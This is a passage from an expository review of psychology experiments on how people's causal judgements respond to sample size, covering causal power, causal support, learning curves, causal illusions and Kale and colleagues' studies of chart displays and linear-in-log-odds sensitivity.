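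A second experiment, with 38 students, left out the questions about the "before" picture and asked people how confident they were in their own strength estimate. The average ratings, out of 100, were:

| Rating | Small virtual sample | Medium | Large | 16 patients | 64 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, confidence before results | 39.5 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 49.5 | 64.3 |
| Experiment 1, strength | 37.8 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
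| Experiment 1, confidence after results | 44.2 | 60.5 | 69.8 | 51.4 | 65.0 |
| Experiment 2, strength | 36.7 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Experiment 2, confidence in strength estimate | 62.8 | 70.2 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 73.6 |

Confidence rose with sample size in both experiments, as it should. Quadrupling the number of patients raised final confidence by 13.6 points in the first experiment but by only 5.8 in the second. Participants in the first experiment were told to think about the size of the group before every judgement, which may account for some of the difference, although the confidence question also changed between experiments. There is no way to tell whether either increase was large enough, because a confidence rating of 65 out of 100 does not correspond to any particular probability.

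Strength ratings also rose with the number of patients, by about six and a half points in both experiments, although causal power was the same. They rose by more than 20 points between the small and large virtual samples. Liljeholm and Cheng's explanation is that people estimate causal power but conflate it with how confident they are. The ratings made before the results support this. Across the conditions of the first experiment, those earlier ratings correlated with the gap between people's strength ratings and the true causal power (0.72 for weak minerals and 0.89 for strong ones). They also predicted the gaps in the second experiment, among different people, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91.

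Many participants, though, distinguished strength from confidence. In the first experiment, 21 people gave a strength of 100 when causal power was 1, both for the smallest virtual sample (4 patients) and for the largest (64), but their average confidence rose from 49.1 to 90.7. One mineral could even get a lower strength rating than another but a higher confidence rating. A weak mineral with 64 informative patients got an average strength of about 26 and a final confidence of about 66, while a perfect mineral with only 4 got about 56 for strength and 44 for confidence. ΔP had a magnitude of 0.25 for both minerals.

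Besides conflation, strength ratings were lower in small virtual samples because some people apparently reported ΔP, which falls with the virtual sample when causal power is fixed. For the perfect minerals with small and medium virtual samples, 27 of 208 ratings matched ΔP exactly and 99 matched causal power. The average rating was 61.1 for the small samples and 86.2 for the medium ones, a difference of 25 points. When Liljeholm and Cheng removed everyone who had given even one ΔP answer, the difference fell to 16 points.

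Some of the remaining difference may be reasonable. If a mineral gives headaches to all four patients who would not otherwise have had one, its causal power is 1, but a cautious estimate should be lower because the result could be partly due to chance. With a uniform prior on strength, the Bayesian average is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 out of 100. For 64 out of 64 patients, it is 98. The group that judged whether minerals produced headaches gave ratings of 46 and 99. Caution therefore explains part, but not most, of the low rating for the small sample.

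For weak minerals, by contrast, caution should raise estimates from small samples. One headache in four gives a Bayesian average of 33, and 16 in 64 gives 26, so the estimate should fall as the sample grows. The ratings rose instead, from 12 to 21. A likely reason is the "no influence" box, which counted as a strength of zero. Participants ticked it in 40 of 104 judgements of weak minerals with small virtual samples. To decide whether to tick it, they first had to judge whether the mineral had any effect, a structure judgement that sample size should affect. Liljeholm and Cheng suggest that the box may have drawn attention to that question.

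One result suggests that people attend to proportions even when they rate confidence. In one group of 64 patients, 48 already had headaches, and in another group of 16, 4 did. Only patients without headaches can show whether a mineral produces them, and the larger group had 16 such patients while the smaller had 12. Yet average confidence before the results was 41.5 for the larger group and 50.6 for the smaller. Liljeholm and Cheng suggest that when headaches are common, people suspect that any new ones have other causes. Participants may also have looked at the fraction of patients without headaches and given too little weight to the number. Among participants who judged whether the mineral relieved headaches, the corresponding ratings did not differ significantly.

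An experiment at the same university, published in 2008, found that sample size had practically no effect on judgements of causal strength. Seventy-four students saw pictures of DNA strands, some exposed to a protein and some not. To judge how strongly the protein turned a gene on, they imagined 100 strands with the gene off and estimated in how many the protein would turn it on. For a protein that turned genes off, they imagined 100 strands with the gene on and estimated in how many it would turn the gene off. Their answers varied greatly with causal power but were virtually identical for samples of 16 and 64.

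This is how a strength judgement should behave. If the students had judged whether there was a link, the benchmark would have changed a great deal with sample size. When the effect appears in a quarter of the exposed strands and none of the unexposed ones, causal support is 0.85 with 16 strands per group and 8.69 with 64. A neutral reader's belief in a link should rise from 70 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

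It is unclear why strength ratings rose with sample size in the headache experiments but not here. In both, participants gave a number out of 100 in a new set of cases. The early confidence question cannot explain the difference, because the rise was the same without it. The "no influence" box and the confidence question after each strength estimate are better candidates, since both encourage participants to think about certainty. But the experiments also differed in their stories and designs, and no experiment has changed these features one at a time.

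Confidence in a causal judgement can also vary when people judge a single event rather than a sample. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling confidence in causal judgments*, gave 3,020 people short stories about single events. In one, Joe wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another, and he draws both. The stories included the chance of drawing each colour. Participants said to what extent he won because of the green ball and how confident they were in that answer.

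These chances influenced confidence. The results fitted a model in which people imagine other ways the draws could have gone, and are more confident when the effect of the cause varies less across these alternatives. But participants already knew the chances, so more draws would have taught them nothing, and the experiment does not bear directly on sample size. It does illustrate a difficulty in measuring confidence, which is that better evidence has little room to raise ratings that are already high. *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2022), their conference paper on the same experiment, reported an average confidence of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, with only small differences between conditions.

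### Learning one case at a time

Outside the laboratory, evidence often arrives one case at a time, and many experiments present it the same way. Typically, people's ratings of a real cause start near zero, rise quickly and then level off, which looks like a response to sample size.

In an experiment that the psychologist David Shanks described in 1995, participants saw 40 tanks one after another, some of them camouflaged, and saw whether mines destroyed each one. After every five tanks, they rated the effect of the camouflage from −100 (it strongly prevents destruction) to 100 (it strongly causes it). For one group, mines destroyed 75 per cent of the camouflaged tanks and 25 per cent of the others, and for another group these rates were reversed. In both groups the ratings moved away from zero as participants saw more tanks, rapidly at first and then more slowly. For two further groups the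 camouflage made no difference. The group that saw 75 per cent of all tanks destroyed rated the camouflage higher early on than the group that saw 25 per cent destroyed, but both groups' ratings ended close to zero.

A learning curve like this does not require any grasp of sample size. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of animal conditioning from 1972 that Shanks and others have applied to causal learning, produces one with a simple rule:

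new strength = old strength + learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it does not. If a cause always produces its effect, nothing else is present and the learning rate is 0.1, strength is 0.65 after 10 cases, 0.88 after 20 and 0.99 after 40. Strength rises only because each case closes a tenth of the remaining gap between strength and 1. The model has no term for the number of cases or for uncertainty.

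A Bayesian estimate of strength also starts near zero if it initially assumes that the camouflage is equally likely to help or harm, and it moves away from zero as evidence accumulates. In a simulation of Shanks's experiment, a learner using such an estimate learned faster than the participants did. The participants may have been slower because they responded too little to the number of cases, but forgetting could equally explain the difference, since the simulated learner remembered all 40 tanks perfectly.

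A causal rating also may not reflect all the cases a person has seen. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite two experiments in which people who gave repeated ratings seemed to rely mainly on what they had seen since their previous rating. If so, the relevant sample is the latest block of cases rather than the whole sequence.

Causal support can be much lower for the latest block of cases than for the whole sample. Suppose the effect occurs in 12 of 30 cases with the cause and in none of 30 without it. Causal support is then 6.97, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. In a block of ten cases with the same proportions, the effect occurs in 2 of 5 cases with the cause and in none of 5 without it. Causal support for that block is 0.37, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Someone who judged only from the latest block would therefore seem to hardly respond to a sample of 60.

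Griffiths and Tenenbaum used this idea to explain a puzzle in experiments by Lober and Shanks. When people read summary tables that all had a ΔP of 0.4, their ratings dipped for the tables with the weakest evidence for a link. The dip disappeared when other people saw the same proportions case by case. This second group gave ratings after blocks of 10 to 20 cases, and causal support predicts almost no dip in samples that small. When calculated from the blocks each person had seen, causal support correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings, against 0.70 for ΔP. The explanation is less convincing for individual ratings, where the two measures did about equally well in two of the three experiments and no correlation was above 0.5.

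If people learn from accumulating cases, their belief in a worthless treatment should fade with enough experience. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) define these illusions as beliefs that two unrelated events are causally connected, and link them to pseudoscience and superstition. Such illusions are easy to create in the laboratory. If most patients take a useless drug and most patients recover, participants see many recoveries after treatment and tend to credit the drug.

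Under the Rescorla–Wagner model, this is a temporary error. At first, the drug gains some associative strength from recoveries that would have happened anyway. As cases without the drug accumulate, that strength shifts to the background, and the drug's strength returns towards ΔP, which is zero.

In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) showed one group of participants 48 cases and another 288. The potential cause and the outcome were both frequent but uncorrelated. They found moderate evidence that the longer training did not change the illusion that one caused the other. Repeatedly asking participants for their causal impressions during the task did weaken the illusion.

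Under the benchmark, the 240 extra cases should have moderately reduced the illusion but not eliminated it. Evidence against a link accumulates slowly, and increasing the sample from 48 to 288 cases lowers causal support by only about 0.9. Someone who gave the link even odds after 48 cases should therefore give it a probability of about 29 per cent after 288. Estimates of the link's strength should also improve, because the random error in an estimated difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size. An illusion that was only chance error should have fallen to about 40 per cent of its original size.

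The illusion did not detectably weaken as people saw more evidence, which still counts against the view that they were estimating strength well and merely needed more data. It did weaken when they had to make judgements more often, though the reason is less clear. Repeated questions may have made people compare the cases with and without the cause, or kept them from relying on an early impression.

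### Wording, response format and presentation

Whether the number of cases should matter depends on how the question is worded, but people do not always answer the question as worded. In their first experiment, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had 108 students rate chemicals from 0 (the chemical does not cause the gene to be expressed at all) to 20 (it causes it every time), which sounds like a scale of strength. The students gave higher ratings to a chemical with counts of 7 and 0 out of 100 than to one with counts of 53 and 46. This order matches causal support and is the reverse of the order given by causal power.

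Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that ordinary causal ratings often express structure judgements, but a 2007 analysis by Perales and Shanks suggests otherwise. They pooled 114 conditions from 17 experiments with case-by-case learning and found that causal support fitted the ratings worst of all the models they tested. However, their analysis did not account for whether participants knew the direction in which the cause could work, which changes the value of causal support. It also included only experiments that asked general questions about the relationship, which participants could answer by reporting strength, certainty or a mixture of the two.

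Ratings of single events also show this mixture. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022) reports that people tended to give all-or-nothing answers when they were confident and intermediate ones when they were not. They also gave intermediate ratings to causes they considered weak. A rating of 50 can therefore mean either that the person thinks the cause is half as strong as possible or that they don't know.

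Asking separate questions avoids some of this ambiguity. *How multiple causes combine* (2015), for example, describes an experiment in which participants first chose between "produces", "no influence" and "can't tell", then rated the strength of the influence, and then their confidence in that rating. The headache experiments suggest that even separate questions do not fully separate the answers.

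The question was much the same, so the response format may explain why rankings revealed an effect that White's ratings had not. But a ranking also puts large and small samples side by side. The headache experiments invited the same comparison less directly, because every participant judged groups of 16 and groups of 64. When one feature changes from screen to screen, people may infer that the experimenter expects them to use it.

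Research on non-causal judgements suggests that people respond more to sample size when they can compare several sample sizes. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, describe a similar conflict in that research, with one group of studies finding that people attend to sample size and another finding that they ignore it. *Relative Insensitivity to Sample Sizes in Judgments of Frequency Distributions* attributes some of the apparent attentiveness to experiments that show the same person several sample sizes. In six experiments that mostly avoided such comparisons by giving different people different sample sizes, confidence was only slightly higher when the sample was 50, 100 or 400 times as large. Someone reading about a single drug trial likewise has no smaller trial to compare it with.

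The overall pattern of ratings can be similar whether people read a summary of the data or observe the events as they happen. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 82 students to judge from printed counts whether electric fields made compounds emit more particles. Another 40 people saw and heard particles arrive during 30 seconds without a magnetic field and 30 seconds with one. The average ratings in the two experiments correlated at 0.975.

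People who read the numbers and people who watched the particles differed mainly where the evidence depended on a small difference between large counts. Two extra particles are better evidence when the counts are 4 and 2 than when they are 52 and 50, and the ratings of people who read the numbers reflected this. Among those who watched the particles, the ratings did not differ significantly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people lose count at around 50, and so are less sure that the difference is small. Showing cases one at a time can therefore weaken people's response to the numbers before they start reasoning about the evidence. But memory cannot explain the null result in White's fourth experiment, which showed participants all the cases at once in a list.

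## How far do people fall short when judging a treatment effect from data?

Confidence ratings can show that people respond to sample size, but not whether they respond enough. Probability judgements can show both, because they can be compared with a correct value once the data and the prior are fixed. Kale and colleagues therefore asked people to assign probabilities to causal graphs and compared the answers with causal support. In their first experiment, participants judged whether a treatment prevents a disease.

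### The voting task

Participants played an analyst whom a company had hired to interpret data on experimental treatments. For each treatment, they saw how many people had received it, how many carried a gene known to cause the disease, and how many had fallen ill. A data set of 1,000 people might look like this, with the number of ill people as a fraction of each group:

| | No treatment | Treatment |
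|---|---|---|
| No gene | 60/300 | 48/300 |
| Gene | 120/200 | 96/200 |

In this example, 36 per cent of untreated people and 29 per cent of treated people fell ill.

Participants split 100 votes between two graphs. Both graphs had arrows to the disease from the gene and from unobserved causes, but only one had an arrow from the treatment. Participants therefore didn't have to judge whether the gene had an effect. The gene still mattered because carriers fell ill more often, which gave the treatment more chances to prevent an illness. When participants typed one number, the page filled in the other to make a total of 100, and they could then adjust both. They got no feedback. They earned $2, plus 25 cents for every answer within five percentage points of the benchmark.

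Kale and colleagues simulated 16 kinds of data set by combining four sample sizes (100, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 people) with four levels of effectiveness. The treatment prevented 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the illnesses that would otherwise have occurred. Because the counts came from random draws, a treatment could look better or worse than it was, as in a real trial. Each participant judged one data set of every kind, along with two attention checks.

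If the counts matched the underlying rates exactly, a reader who started at even odds should give the graph with the treatment arrow roughly these votes:

| Illnesses prevented | 100 people | 500 people | 1,000 people | 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 per cent | 43 | 65 | 89 | 98 |
| 40 per cent | 75 | Over 99 | Over 99 | Over 99 |

In the middle row, the illness rates are 36 and 29 per cent at every sample size. A reader should slightly doubt that the treatment works when the sample is 100 people, and be nearly certain that it does when the sample is 1,500.

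### Sensitivity and bias

An answer can miss the benchmark because the person responds too weakly to evidence or because the person leans towards one explanation whatever the evidence. To separate the two, Kale and colleagues used a linear-in-log-odds (LLO) model, which puts both the answers and the benchmark on the log-odds scale and draws a straight line through them:

log (votes for a link / votes for no link) = intercept + slope × causal support

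The slope measures sensitivity. A slope of one means that the log odds of the votes change by the same amount as causal support. The intercept measures bias, because it is the answer people give when causal support is zero. An intercept of zero means 50 votes for each graph.

Taking exponentials of both sides shows what a low slope does:

odds in the votes = e^intercept × (likelihood ratio)^slope

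The slope is an exponent on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the data are with the link as without it. If the ratio is 100, a person with a slope of 0.5 and no bias would answer as if it were only 10, and give the link 91 votes out of 100 instead of 99.

Ada and Ben are two invented respondents. Ada has low sensitivity and no bias (a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of zero). Ben has perfect sensitivity but is biased against the treatment (a slope of one and an intercept of −1).

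| Benchmark probability of a link | Causal support | Ada's votes | Ben's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 37 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 27 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 63 | 77 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 76 | 97 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 85 | 99.7 |

Ben answers like a perfect Bayesian who gave the treatment a 27 per cent chance before seeing any data. With enough evidence, his answers come close to the benchmark. Ada answers correctly when the data are neutral, but remains unsure when they make a link almost certain.

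Ada and Ben both give 58 votes when the benchmark is 79 per cent, so one answer isn't enough to tell which of them a participant resembles. That takes answers to data sets of different strengths, which is why each participant had to judge so many.

Researchers developed the LLO model to describe how people misjudge probabilities. *Dissecting Bayes*, a study in which participants estimated probabilities from samples of points, writes it in another form:

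log odds of the estimate = slope × log odds of the true probability + (1 − slope) × log odds of p₀

Here p₀ is the only probability the person estimates correctly. If the slope is below one, the person's estimates are too high below p₀ and too low above it. In the voting task, someone with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.5 would have a p₀ of about 34 per cent. This person would give a treatment too few votes when the data were neutral, but too many when the benchmark was 10 per cent and the treatment therefore probably did nothing.

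*Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations* (Kale, 2022) justifies the model by earlier findings that perceived probabilities tend to follow a straight line on the log-odds scale. But a good fit does not reveal why people's estimates are distorted. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) calls such models primarily descriptive and proposes that the distortion arises when the brain makes the best use it can of imprecise internal signals. Participants in the voting task also had to work out the benchmark probability from counts, so a low slope could come from misreading the counts, weighing them badly or having difficulty turning a belief into votes.

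Kale and colleagues fitted a model whose slope and intercept could vary with the display, the sample size and the difference in illness rates between treated and untreated people. The model also accounted for differences between participants and random error in their answers. The analysis was Bayesian, with priors centred on ideal performance (a slope of one and no bias), so any influence from the priors would have made participants look better than they were.

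### Slopes far below one

Slopes were far below one with every display. Kale and colleagues plot the slopes without printing their values, but they describe those in their second experiment as closer to zero than to one, similar to the first. With a slope of 0.5 or less, people treat evidence of 100 to 1 as no stronger than 10 to 1.

The payments give another rough measure of accuracy. The average participant earned $2.50, which amounts to two bonuses in 18 trials. Typing random numbers would have earned one or two. Bonuses were hard to earn, since 90 votes for a near-certain effect earned nothing. But giving all 100 votes to the strongest treatment whenever the sample had at least 500 people would usually have earned three bonuses from those trials alone. Many participants were evidently too cautious when the data made the answer almost certain.

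Carelessness may explain some of this shortfall. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and they spent about nine minutes on the whole experiment. Kale and colleagues recruited 548 people and analysed the answers of 408, excluding the rest based on an attention check. There were two such checks, the simulated data sets with the highest and the lowest causal support. The preregistered plan, published before data collection, was to exclude anyone who gave the more likely explanation fewer than 50 votes on either check, which would have removed 48 per cent of the sample. Kale and colleagues judged this rule too strict and used only the easier check, which removed 26 per cent.

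The relaxed rule kept about 120 people whom the original rule would have excluded, or roughly three in ten of those analysed. These people had favoured the wrong explanation on one of the two most clear-cut data sets in the experiment. Their answers probably lowered the average slope.

The stricter rule, however, would have removed some attentive people who simply reason badly about data, because it selects people by their answers to the same kind of question that the experiment uses to measure sensitivity. The average slope would then make people look more sensitive than they are. The gap between the rules makes the exact size of the shortfall uncertain for people in general. It is also uncertain for professionals, because data analysts may be more sensitive than crowdworkers, as Kale and colleagues acknowledge. Hullman recommends repeating the study with analysts.

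### Five ways to show the same counts

Kale and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five displays, aiming for about 80 people per display after exclusions:

- **Text tables** printed the number of ill people as a fraction of each group, as in the example above.
- **Icon arrays** showed a circle for every person, filled for those who fell ill and open for those who stayed well.
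- **Bar charts** showed the counts as the heights of bars, in the same four groups.
- **Aggregating bars** let participants click to merge the treated with the untreated, or gene carriers with non-carriers.
- **Cross-filtering bars** were three linked charts, one each for treatment, gene and disease. Clicking a bar restricted the other charts to the people in that bar, so clicking "treatment" showed how many treated people had fallen ill.

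No display was reliably better than the text table. Earlier research gave some reason to expect icon arrays to do well, since people had reasoned better about probabilities when they saw them as counts of individuals. Bar charts and clickable charts are standard in commercial software for exploring data.

The only reliable difference concerned people who had the cross-filtering bars and never clicked on them, whose slope was about zero. People who did click had reliably higher slopes, similar to those of people with the other displays. Without a click, the bars show how many people took the treatment and how many fell ill, but not how many of the treated fell ill. No one could judge the treatment from that, so the result is a useful check that the slope measures what it should.

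Clicking on the aggregating bars was associated with lower sensitivity, but not reliably. Click records suggest this may be because users grouped people by gene almost as often as by treatment, although the question was only about treatment. Users of the cross-filtering bars selected people by treatment much more often than by gene. Kale and colleagues conclude that interaction helps only when people use it to produce the comparison that distinguishes the two explanations, which here was between illness with and without the treatment.

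That conclusion fits the records, but participants chose whether to click and on what, so those who made the right comparison may have understood the task better from the start. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* tested a related idea with static charts, which need no clicking. Adding charts of what might have happened under different circumstances improved readers' understanding of the data.

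The experiment found no reliable difference between displays, but with about 80 people per display and noisy answers, it could have missed a moderate advantage. Wang, Borland, Peck and colleagues studied how people's existing causal beliefs affect their reading of charts, and their results suggest that the type of chart may influence causal inference. Still, any advantage that the experiment missed would have to be small compared with how far the slopes were from one.

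### Evidence for and against the treatment

Participants were more sensitive to the evidence when treated people had fallen ill more often than untreated people. This was true for text tables, icon arrays, bar charts, aggregating bars when participants didn't click them, and cross-filtering bars when they did. When treated people had done better, sensitivity was similar across all displays. The small differences between displays therefore came partly from how people responded to evidence against the treatment.

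Hullman writes that the researchers had not expected this. She raises the possibility that people look for disconfirming evidence because it is the easiest way to test whether a process produced the data. Kale and colleagues add that this might be somewhat rational, because one contrary case can refute a general claim that no number of favourable cases could prove.

That defence does not apply well to this task. The claim was that the treatment prevents some illnesses, and even when a treatment prevents one illness in ten, more treated than untreated people can fall ill by chance. Such results make an effect less probable but do not refute it. None of the simulated treatments caused illness, so chance produced every data set in which the treated people did worse.

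The greater sensitivity may also come partly from the shape of the benchmark, because evidence against a link accumulates much more slowly than evidence for one. In a sample of 1,500, causal support is about −2.6 if illness rates are exactly equal with and without the treatment, and about 21 if the treatment prevents 40 per cent of illnesses. Suppose someone gives the ineffective treatment 20 votes and the effective one 80. These answers are equally far from 50, with log odds of −1.4 and 1.4, but the first is more than half of the benchmark value and the second is about a fifteenth. A person who responds equally to evidence for and against a link, and who avoids extreme answers, could therefore look much more responsive to evidence against it.

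This can also affect the LLO model, because it assumes a straight line within each combination of conditions and cannot fully separate the strength of the evidence from its direction. The difference in illness rates and the sample size largely determine causal support, so the model has to estimate the effects of three closely related quantities. A cleaner test would compare favourable and unfavourable data sets with equally strong evidence, such as causal support of 2 and −2. Until someone runs that test, the result is better read as a weak response to strong favourable evidence than as a special ability to detect failure.

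### A lean against the treatment

When causal support was zero, participants should have given each graph 50 votes. With text tables, icon arrays, bar charts and aggregating bars, they gave the treatment graph far fewer. Kale and colleagues put this bias at up to 20 per cent, which would mean about 30 votes instead of 50. It was largest for icon arrays. With cross-filtering bars, the average was close to 50.

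Causal support is zero, meaning that the data favour neither graph, only when the treated people have done somewhat better, because the measure penalises the graph with the extra arrow. In a sample of 1,000, it is zero when about 36 per cent of the untreated and 31 per cent of the treated fall ill. Participants who gave the treatment fewer than 50 votes on such data were therefore not simply choosing whichever group had done better.

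Participants may have discounted the lead because it was small, which would be sensible, but discounted it too much. Or they may have started out sceptical, despite being told to treat both explanations as equally likely. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that readers' prior beliefs about causes can change how strong a relationship they see in a chart.

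A fixed suspicion of treatments would not easily explain the cross-filtering result, because random assignment should have spread sceptical people evenly across the displays. Participants who never clicked in the cross-filtering display had seen no evidence about the treatment, so 50 was the obvious vote for them. They may have pulled that display's average towards 50.

Kale and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer explanations with fewer causal links, but they call this speculation. They had not planned to compare biases between displays before collecting the data, and they had expected averages near 50 everywhere. The bias cannot explain the low slopes, because a person with only a bias, like Ben, would still change their answers one for one with the evidence.

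### What happened as samples grew

Kale and colleagues report in their abstract that chart users' causal inferences "tend to be insensitive to sample size", but their result for the treatment task is narrower. They report higher slopes in smaller samples for people who used icon arrays, bar charts and aggregating bars, but not for those who used text tables or cross-filtering bars.

A slope that falls as the sample grows means that people's answers do not keep up with the benchmark, but people may still be taking sample size into account. The benchmark separates effective from worthless treatments much more strongly in larger samples. In a sample of 100, causal support is about −1.2 for a worthless treatment and 1.1 for one that prevents 40 per cent of illnesses, a difference of 2.3. In a sample of 1,500, the difference is about 24.

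A hypothetical respondent who looks only at percentages might give the worthless treatment 35 votes out of 100 and the effective one 65, whatever the sample size. The log odds of her two answers differ by 1.24. Dividing this by the difference in causal support gives a slope of about 0.53 for 100 people and 0.05 for 1,500. Her slope falls tenfold because the difference in causal support grows with the sample size while her answers stay the same.

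Dan gives the same answers as Cleo for 100 people. For 1,500 people, he gives the worthless treatment 25 votes and the effective one 85. He adjusts both answers in the right direction for the larger sample, but his slope still falls from 0.53 to about 0.12.

People who ignore sample size and people who give it too little weight would therefore both show a falling slope. Only the steepness of the fall can distinguish them, and ignoring sample size entirely would produce a very steep one. The earlier experiments fit underweighting better, because most people in them ranked larger studies correctly and gave higher confidence ratings to larger samples. Hullman likewise describes a strong tendency to discount sample size, which is weaker than ignoring it.

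People can under-respond to evidence even when their slope is the same at every sample size. If someone's slope is always 0.3, the log odds of their votes grow in proportion to causal support, but at three tenths of the proper rate. People who used text tables may have done something close to this. Their slopes too were far below one, so they also changed their answers too little as the evidence grew. The researchers did not report an additional discount for large samples in this group, though there may have been one.

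The design of the displays may explain part of the contrast. A text table shows the number of people in each group. On the bar charts, Kale and colleagues ended the vertical axis at the largest count in each data set. Samples of 100 and 1,500 people with identical percentages would therefore produce bars of the same height, and only the numbers along the axis would differ. Many people probably looked at the bars and not at the axis.

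This explanation fits the icon array results less well. Icon arrays show every person as a separate circle, so they should have helped if people only needed to see the size of the sample. Kale and colleagues mention two possible explanations. People may perceive large numbers as smaller than they are, or they may be reluctant to be certain however large the sample is. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two.

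Participants could compare sample sizes because each judged all four in random order. People who read about only one trial might therefore discount large samples more.

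## What happens when people must detect the influence of a third factor?

In the treatment task, participants knew that the gene caused the disease and had to judge the treatment. Kale and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants knew that the treatment worked and had to judge the gene. The gene might cause the disease, stop the treatment from working, do both or neither, so the benchmark compared four graphs instead of two.

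### Four explanations instead of two

The model has four strengths. Unobserved causes produce the disease with probability u, and the gene produces it with probability g. The treatment prevents it with probability t, but in people with the gene, the gene blocks the treatment with probability b. The risk of disease is then:

- **No gene, no treatment:** u
- **No gene, treatment:** u(1 − t)
- **Gene, no treatment:** u + g − ug
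- **Gene, treatment:** (u + g − ug)(1 − t(1 − b))

The graphs differ only in whether they fix g, b, both or neither at zero. As before, the benchmark averages over all values of the strengths that each graph leaves free.

Kale and colleagues set u at 0.2 and t at 0.8 in their simulations, and gave 40 per cent of people the gene. They varied g and b separately, using 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for each, and drew samples of 100 and 1,000 people. That makes 18 kinds of data set. In a sample of 1,000 that matched these rates exactly, 60 of 300 untreated people without the gene would fall ill, and 12 of 300 treated ones. For gene carriers, the numbers would depend on what the gene did (here with strengths of either 0 or 0.7):

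| What the gene affects | Ill carriers, untreated | Ill carriers, treated | Illnesses prevented in carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40/200 | 8/200 | 80% |
| Disease only | 152/200 | 30/200 | 80% |
| Treatment only | 40/200 | 30/200 | About a quarter |
| Both | 152/200 | 116/200 | About a quarter |

Among untreated people, carriers of the gene fall ill more often, which reveals the gene's effect on the disease. Its effect on the treatment is harder to detect. Among treated people, 15 per cent of carriers and 4 per cent of non-carriers fall ill whether the gene only causes the disease or only blocks the treatment, so comparing these two groups cannot distinguish the two possibilities. To do that, people must compare how much the treatment lowers the risk in carriers with how much it lowers the risk in non-carriers.

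If each graph has a prior probability of 25 per cent, the log odds that the gene affects both are

log [P(data | both) / (P(data | neither) + P(data | disease only) + P(data | treatment only))]

When all four graphs make the data equally probable, the probability of "both" stays at 25 per cent.

Kale and colleagues' printed formula, repeated in Kale's dissertation, adds the log of 0.25/0.75 to this expression. Taken literally, it counts the prior twice. The denominator already has three terms, so data equally probable under every explanation would give odds of one to nine, or 10 per cent, although the paper gives 25 per cent as the right answer in that case. The extra term is a constant, so it can't change the slopes, but it could affect the bias. If the analysis used the formula as printed, the correct response to the data it treated as neutral was 50 votes out of 100, not 25.

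The benchmark can also test each arrow separately. The log odds that the gene affects the disease, whatever it does to the treatment, are

log [(P(data | both) + P(data | disease only)) / (P(data | neither) + P(data | treatment only))]

Swapping "disease only" and "treatment only" gives the version for the gene's effect on the treatment. Each side of the comparison now has two graphs, so the prior odds are even.

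Suppose the data are equally probable under "neither" and "treatment only", 6 times as probable under "disease only" and 12 times as probable under "both". The probability of "both" is 12/20, or 60 per cent. The probability that the gene affects the disease is 18/20, or 90 per cent, and that it affects the treatment, 13/20, or 65 per cent. If we ignore the Occam penalty, a sample ten times as large with the same percentages would raise each ratio to its tenth power. "Both" would then be about a thousand times as probable as "disease only", and a reader's confidence in "both" should rise from 60 to 99.9 per cent.

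### The same weak response to evidence

Participants split 100 votes among the four graphs. When they typed a number for one graph, the page spread the remaining votes evenly over the unused ones. Participants adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. Kale and colleagues recruited 703 people and analysed the answers of 519.

They again relaxed their planned exclusion rule, which was to drop anyone who gave "both" fewer than 25 votes on the data set that supported it most strongly. That rule would have removed 39 per cent of recruits, so they lowered the limit to 20 votes and removed 26 per cent. Even the planned rule would have kept someone who gave every graph 25 votes on every trial. But the lower limit let in about 90 people who rated "both" below its prior probability on the data set that most favoured it.

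Slopes in the linear-in-log-odds model were closer to zero than to one with all five displays. As in the treatment task, clicking on the cross-filtering bars seemed to help and clicking on the aggregating bars seemed to hurt, but neither difference was reliable. This surprised the researchers, who had expected interaction to be more useful in this task because a clickable chart lets people build the two-step comparison it requires. Users of the cross-filtering bars clicked more often and made more of the relevant comparisons than users of the aggregating bars.

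People were also more sensitive when the data suggested that the gene had little effect. This matches their stronger response to unfavourable evidence in the treatment task, and both may come partly from the shape of the benchmark.

Sensitivity was lower in samples of 1,000 than in samples of 100 for every display except the cross-filtering bars. This time the text tables showed the drop too, so the rescaled axes of the bar charts can't fully explain the weak response to large samples. The cross-filtering bars may be an exception because people who never clicked on them had little evidence to use at either sample size, so their sensitivity was already near zero in the smaller samples and couldn't fall much further.

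When the data were neutral, people gave "both" fewer than 25 votes with every display except text tables. "Both" has the most arrows, so this fits the preference for simpler explanations that Kale and colleagues suggest. But a general preference for simplicity should have produced a bias with the same displays in each task. Text tables produced a clear bias in the treatment task and none here, while cross-filtering bars produced one here but not in the treatment task. The researchers conclude that the biases depend on the task.

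### What people said they looked at

At the end, Kale and colleagues asked participants how they had used the charts, what patterns they had looked for and what comparisons they had made. Of the 519 answers, 235 described no strategy. Among the other 284:

- 222 people, nearly four in five, described a sound way to judge the gene's effect on the disease
- 168 (59 per cent) described a sound way to judge its effect on the treatment
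- 81 (29 per cent) mentioned sample size
- 42 (15 per cent) said they were confused or described a wrong strategy

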